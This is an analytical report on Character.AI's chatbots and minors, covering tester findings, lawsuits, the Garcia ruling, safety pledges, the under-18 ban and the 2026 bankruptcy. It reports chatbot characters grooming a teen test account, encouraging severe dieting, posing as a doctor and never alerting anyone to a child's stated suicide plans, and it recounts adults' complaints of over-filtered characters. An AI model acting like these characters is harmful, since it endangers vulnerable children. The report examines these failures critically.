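Character.AI argues in its defence that its characters are fiction, users create them, and the testers did not behave like real users. Co-founder Shazeer once asked in an interview with one of the company's investors, "What standard do you hold a comic book you're reading to?" In Axios' *Chatbot companions pose dangers to teens* (2024), the company describes its characters as fictional personas designed for entertainment rather than companionship.

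Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, responded to the ParentsTogether study in a statement to the *Washington Post*, which Futurism also quoted. Ruoti said that such testing "does not mirror typical user behavior", but accepted a responsibility to keep improving the platform. Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI is dangerous for teens, experts say* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, includes more of the company's response. Ruoti complained that the report ignored the platform's purpose, which includes "creative fan fiction and fictional roleplay", and said that users under 18 could access only a narrower set of characters. The company confirmed that users had made two of the celebrity characters in the report, and it removed them. A spokesperson called the word "grooming" a "harmful misnomer" because these exchanges are not between two people.

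This is partly fair, since nobody was behind Anderley planning to abuse a child. But Seigfried-Spellar was concerned that children who get used to this treatment from a chatbot may become desensitised to it from an adult, and that risk doesn't depend on the chatbot having intentions.

The comic-book comparison is weaker because an editor can read a comic before a child does, while a character generates new replies to a particular child who may have just said something alarming. The narrower selection of characters for under-18s evidently wasn't narrow enough, since the testers found Enticed Stepsister from an account registered to a 14-year-old.

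Ruoti is probably right that most users do not behave like the testers, but confiding in a chatbot about something serious is not rare. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* cites a survey in which 33% of teenage users of AI companions had chosen to discuss important matters with one instead of a person. Safety tests also have to cover unusual situations, such as a suicidal child using the chatbot.

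Character.AI was in the best position to determine how common the problem was. It had the conversations and could have published how often its filters fired on minors' accounts, or paid an outside auditor to sample them. It refused to tell Futurism even what proportion of its users were under 18.

### Users who want fewer filters

Many adults had the opposite complaint. In 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore*, from mid-2024, users said characters had become repetitive and evasive. One said the filter got in the way even though the chats weren't sexual, and that an imitation of a *Street Fighter* character would no longer fight. Another liked to role-play dark stories because "not every story is sparkles and fun". Character.AI denied making major changes and said some users might have been in a test.

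These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post on Reddit, but they fit what the testers found. A filter can frustrate adults without doing much to protect children. The platform stopped a *Street Fighter* character from fighting, and within a few months it was letting the Anderley character groom a user who claimed to be 15.

There is also some evidence of benefit. 404 Media mentions a Stanford study in which some people credited Replika with saving their lives, and notes that others have blamed the app for mental crises. Common Sense Media, which wants under-18s kept off Character.AI, accepts that the platform's characters can encourage creative writing and give useful advice on friendships. It also cites at least two studies suggesting that AI companions may ease loneliness, but considers that evidence shaky.

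The users who credit Replika with saving their lives deserve to be taken seriously, but their accounts have much the same weakness as the 800 complaints. Both are people's own reports of how a chatbot affected them, and neither can show what would have happened without it. A trial that randomly gave some lonely adults access to a companion chatbot would test the benefits better. Running the same trial on children would be much harder to justify.

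## Lawsuits and safety pledges: did the platforms become safer?

The families who sued Character.AI had to prove that a chatbot had harmed a particular child, which no test of the chatbot can show. Even without a verdict, the suits seem to have pushed the company to act. It announced one safety pledge on the day of the first suit and another three days after the second.

### What the families alleged

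Megan Garcia filed the first suit, against the company, its two founders and Google, in a Florida federal court on 22 October 2024. It followed the death of Sewell Setzer III on 28 February, which Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, puts in April, apparently by mistake. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by one of the groups representing Setzer's parents, lists claims including negligence, deceptive trade practices and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a family has to show that a defective product caused an injury, but not that the maker was careless.

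Two Texas families sued on 9 December 2024, alleging self-harm and other injuries. Doe (2025), who seems to be one of the Texas plaintiffs, testified to the Senate under a pseudonym about her autistic teenage son. She said he downloaded the app in 2023, when Apple's store rated it suitable from age 12. Within months he was having daily panic attacks and thoughts of self-harm and homicide, and he lost 20 pounds.

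In September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, filed one of three new suits against the company. Peralta had died in November 2023, before Setzer, so nothing the company changed after his death could have helped her. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites a *60 Minutes* report that Peralta mentioned 55 times on the app that she intended to kill herself, and that the app never alerted her parents or got her help.

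### Did the chatbots cause the harm?

Garcia's case relied heavily on timing. Setzer's parents noticed a steep decline a month or two after he started using the app, and he wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character. Doe describes the same pattern.

A teenager who is already becoming unwell may turn to a chatbot for comfort, so timing alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused the decline. Doctors diagnosed Setzer with anxiety and a mood disorder during the same period. Those conditions could have resulted from his use of the app, contributed separately to his distress, or both. His journal is better evidence because it records his attachment in his own words, but a strong attachment doesn't prove that he would have lived without the app.

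The 55 messages support a different argument, that the company was at fault for ignoring them. Peralta's parents would need to show that the company should have responded and that a response would probably have saved their daughter. They would not need to show that a chatbot made her suicidal. This argument is also hard to prove, but the company's inaction is much easier to document than a chatbot's influence on a child's mind.

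### The May 2025 ruling

Character.AI and Google asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit before trial, and on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway mostly refused. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint is true and asks only whether the law would then allow the plaintiff to win, so the ruling did not decide whether a chatbot harmed Setzer.

The company's main defence was the First Amendment, which limits the power of US courts to penalise speech. The company argued that its users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway agreed that it could assert its users' rights, as MTSU reported, but was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage".

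Tech Justice Law describes the ruling more strongly, saying the judge concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent needed to count as speech. Character.AI was closer to the order on this point when it said, in a statement Futurism published, that the court was not ready to rule on all of the company's arguments.

The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the judge was wrong even to hesitate. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that strings of words are obviously speech and that the real puzzle is who the speaker is. This seems right, but it would not have ended the case, because some of Garcia's claims concerned the app's design.

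Conway allowed the product claims to continue where they arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not from the "ideas or expressions" in it. Goldman calls that division nonsensical because nobody can explain what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He has a point about many features, but anyone can describe a missing age check without quoting the chatbot's replies. The division was also awkward for Garcia because the most disturbing evidence was what the character wrote, and Conway had not settled the legal status of those words.

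Goldman also argues that the First Amendment forbids any requirement to check ages online, so the lack of a check can't be a defect. That argument became weaker a month later, when the Supreme Court in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The decision doesn't settle the question for chatbots, because most of their output isn't pornographic.

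Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and had knowingly helped Character.AI distribute it. Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app. The judge dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because any such conduct was directed at Setzer and not at his mother.

### What the settlement left open

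In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia. According to news reports at the time, they also agreed to settle families' suits in Texas, Colorado and New York.

As a result, no court decided whether the app caused Setzer's death, whether its output is speech, or how much Google knew. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning either. FIRE, a free-speech group that considers the judge's analysis "cursory", notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Other judges can follow the ruling but don't have to.

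### The pledges and what followed

The Kentucky complaint describes what Character.AI promised in October and December 2024. The table compares those promises, and later ones made before the under-18 ban, with what testers and journalists found afterwards.

| Date | Measure | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A helpline pop-up, adjusted models for minors, a revised disclaimer and a notice after an hour's use | About a week later, the pop-up failed to appear in most of Dupré's conversations with mental-health characters |
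| November 2024 | A second set of promises, after Futurism's reports on suicide-themed and grooming characters | Later that month, a pro-anorexia character encouraged severe dieting on a decoy account registered as a 16-year-old's |
| December 2024 | A separate teen model, a reviewed selection of characters for minors and a more prominent disclaimer | In February 2025, Futurism reported that the company had emailed a decoy aged 14 to recommend a school-shooter character |
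| January 2025 | Limits on minors' access to characters based on real people and popular fiction | In September 2025, ParentsTogether Action reported long conversations with Rey and Eeyore from children's accounts |
| Early 2025 | Parental controls | Dupré found them very easy for children to bypass |

These findings lend some support to Al-Sibai's early dismissal of the first pledge, but none shows that a pledge had no effect. The guardrails sometimes worked in the 2025 tests.

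Some of the measures addressed the wrong problem. A disclaimer that a character isn't real does little for a user who already knows this and is attached to the character anyway. A notice after an hour's use doesn't change the replies the user has already received.

The February 2025 email is especially damaging because Character.AI's own system recommended a bad character to an account registered to a 14-year-old, two months after the company had promised minors a reviewed selection. The company could plausibly say that it had missed one bad character among millions, but that would not explain why its system recommended one. Either the reviewers had approved the character or the company did not apply the review to its emails.

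The January limits are harder to assess. In *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*, Dupré wrote only that the company "appears" to have blocked minors from some of its most popular characters. A block on particular characters could have worked as intended and still missed other users' copies of Rey.

The December pledge also left "therapist" and "doctor" characters in place, with a stronger warning against relying on them for professional advice. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that it alleged had presented itself as a licensed doctor.

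### The under-18 ban

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats, and it limited their time with characters in the meantime. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) gives the deadline as 25 November. The change may have taken longer, since a later sworn declaration by the company's chief executive describes "several months" of restrictions, beginning in October, before minors lost access completely.

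This pledge was much stronger than the earlier ones because a child who can't open a chat won't receive any harmful replies, while filters have to catch them one at a time. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that in 30 years of litigation no other company had taken responsibility "in this manner". Garcia told NBC News that the change came "too late".

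The ban works only if the company knows who is under 18. The Kentucky complaint alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date, despite the company's claim to have introduced age assurance. It cites the December 2025 *60 Minutes* report, in which researchers logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide-help message. The complaint says they did this after the company announced the changes, so they may have logged in before the ban took full effect.

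A single login is also a poor test of some kinds of age assurance. If a system estimates age from how someone uses the service, a brief visit by an adult researcher may provide little data. A better test would register decoy accounts with adult ages, use them for several weeks as a 13-year-old might, and record how many the company moved to the restricted version.

The ban also did not cover Stories, a feature in which minors choose a scenario for characters to act out. Kentucky alleges that Stories included explicit relationships and violence. If so, the company had closed the format that let children confide in a character but kept some of the unsuitable content.

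The ban probably protected children who gave their real ages, and there were many of them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company's records showed over 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million, about one in ten, had a declared age under 18. That count leaves out children who claimed to be adults. The ban also gave children a new reason to lie. Those who gave their real ages used to get the teen model, but now they have to claim to be adults to keep chatting, which gives them the adult model. The number who have done so is unknown.

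### The states step in

Kentucky sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026, accusing them of unfair and deceptive practices. The accusations remain unproven. Unlike a family suing over a death, a state can argue that the company misled parents about safety without having to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office reported in *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that several other states had been investigating the company since Garcia's suit. They tried to negotiate terms with it but had no agreement when it filed for bankruptcy. By then, only Kentucky's attorney general had sued.

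In October 2026, dozens of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company's safety changes were not enough. They repeated the objections about false ages and Stories, and added that the ban was voluntary, so a buyer could reverse it. They want any buyer to keep restrictions on minors' open-ended chats and to use age assurance that doesn't rely only on a birth date the user types in. They also want the buyer to remove characters that claim to be doctors, therapists or lawyers.

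### Why the company went bankrupt

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 is a form of US bankruptcy that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

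The figures in the chief executive's declaration suggest that operating costs mattered most. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying 404 Media's reading of the declaration, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Salaries and benefits added about $2.5 million a month, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Even without legal fees or any other expenses, the company would have lost about $4 million in its best month. Its actual operating loss was $8 to 9 million a month as of August.

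The company had already cut its computing bill from $13.8 million a month in 2024, partly by adapting freely available models instead of developing its own. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said in its filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

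The lawsuits still mattered. Many AI companies lose money every month and survive because investors keep funding them. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away from Character.AI. Most likely, high computing costs made the company dependent on new money, and its legal troubles made that money much harder to raise.

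The loss of teenage users looks like a weaker cause. Monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, and subscriptions peaked at $2.8 million that month, long after the ban began. Revenue might have grown faster with teenagers still chatting, but they would also have added to computing costs. The declaration lists 12 million monthly users, well below the 20 million in earlier reports. It is unclear from the declaration whether the company counted them before or after the ban, and the adverts and usage limits may have driven some adults away too.

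### What happens to the claims

A Chapter 11 filing normally pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company. People with claims against it, including injured users, must then seek payment through the bankruptcy. Lenders with rights over specific assets are usually paid first, and most people suing for damages share what is left. If the remainder covers a fifth of the approved claims in their class, a family with a $1 million claim gets $200,000.

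The pause doesn't automatically protect other defendants. Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* describes a suit filed in California in August 2026 that also names Google and the two founders. Google and the founders are now much more attractive targets than a company with little money, so the unanswered questions about Google's role matter more. States can usually continue suits to enforce consumer-protection law, but they generally can't collect money from the company outside the bankruptcy.

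On 2 December 2026, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. Disney, which had earlier demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters, is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property, along with certain legal claims the company holds.

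The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, the buyer would generally not have to pay for harm the chatbots caused under the old owner, and people with claims would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds instead. The judge had not approved either sale by 5 December, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, and Character.AI says it will not transfer any under-18 accounts to the new owner. But it can exclude only the accounts it has identified as belonging to minors. The states believe it recorded a significant amount of children's data as adult data between 2022 and 2025. If they are right, those children's chat histories could be transferred too.
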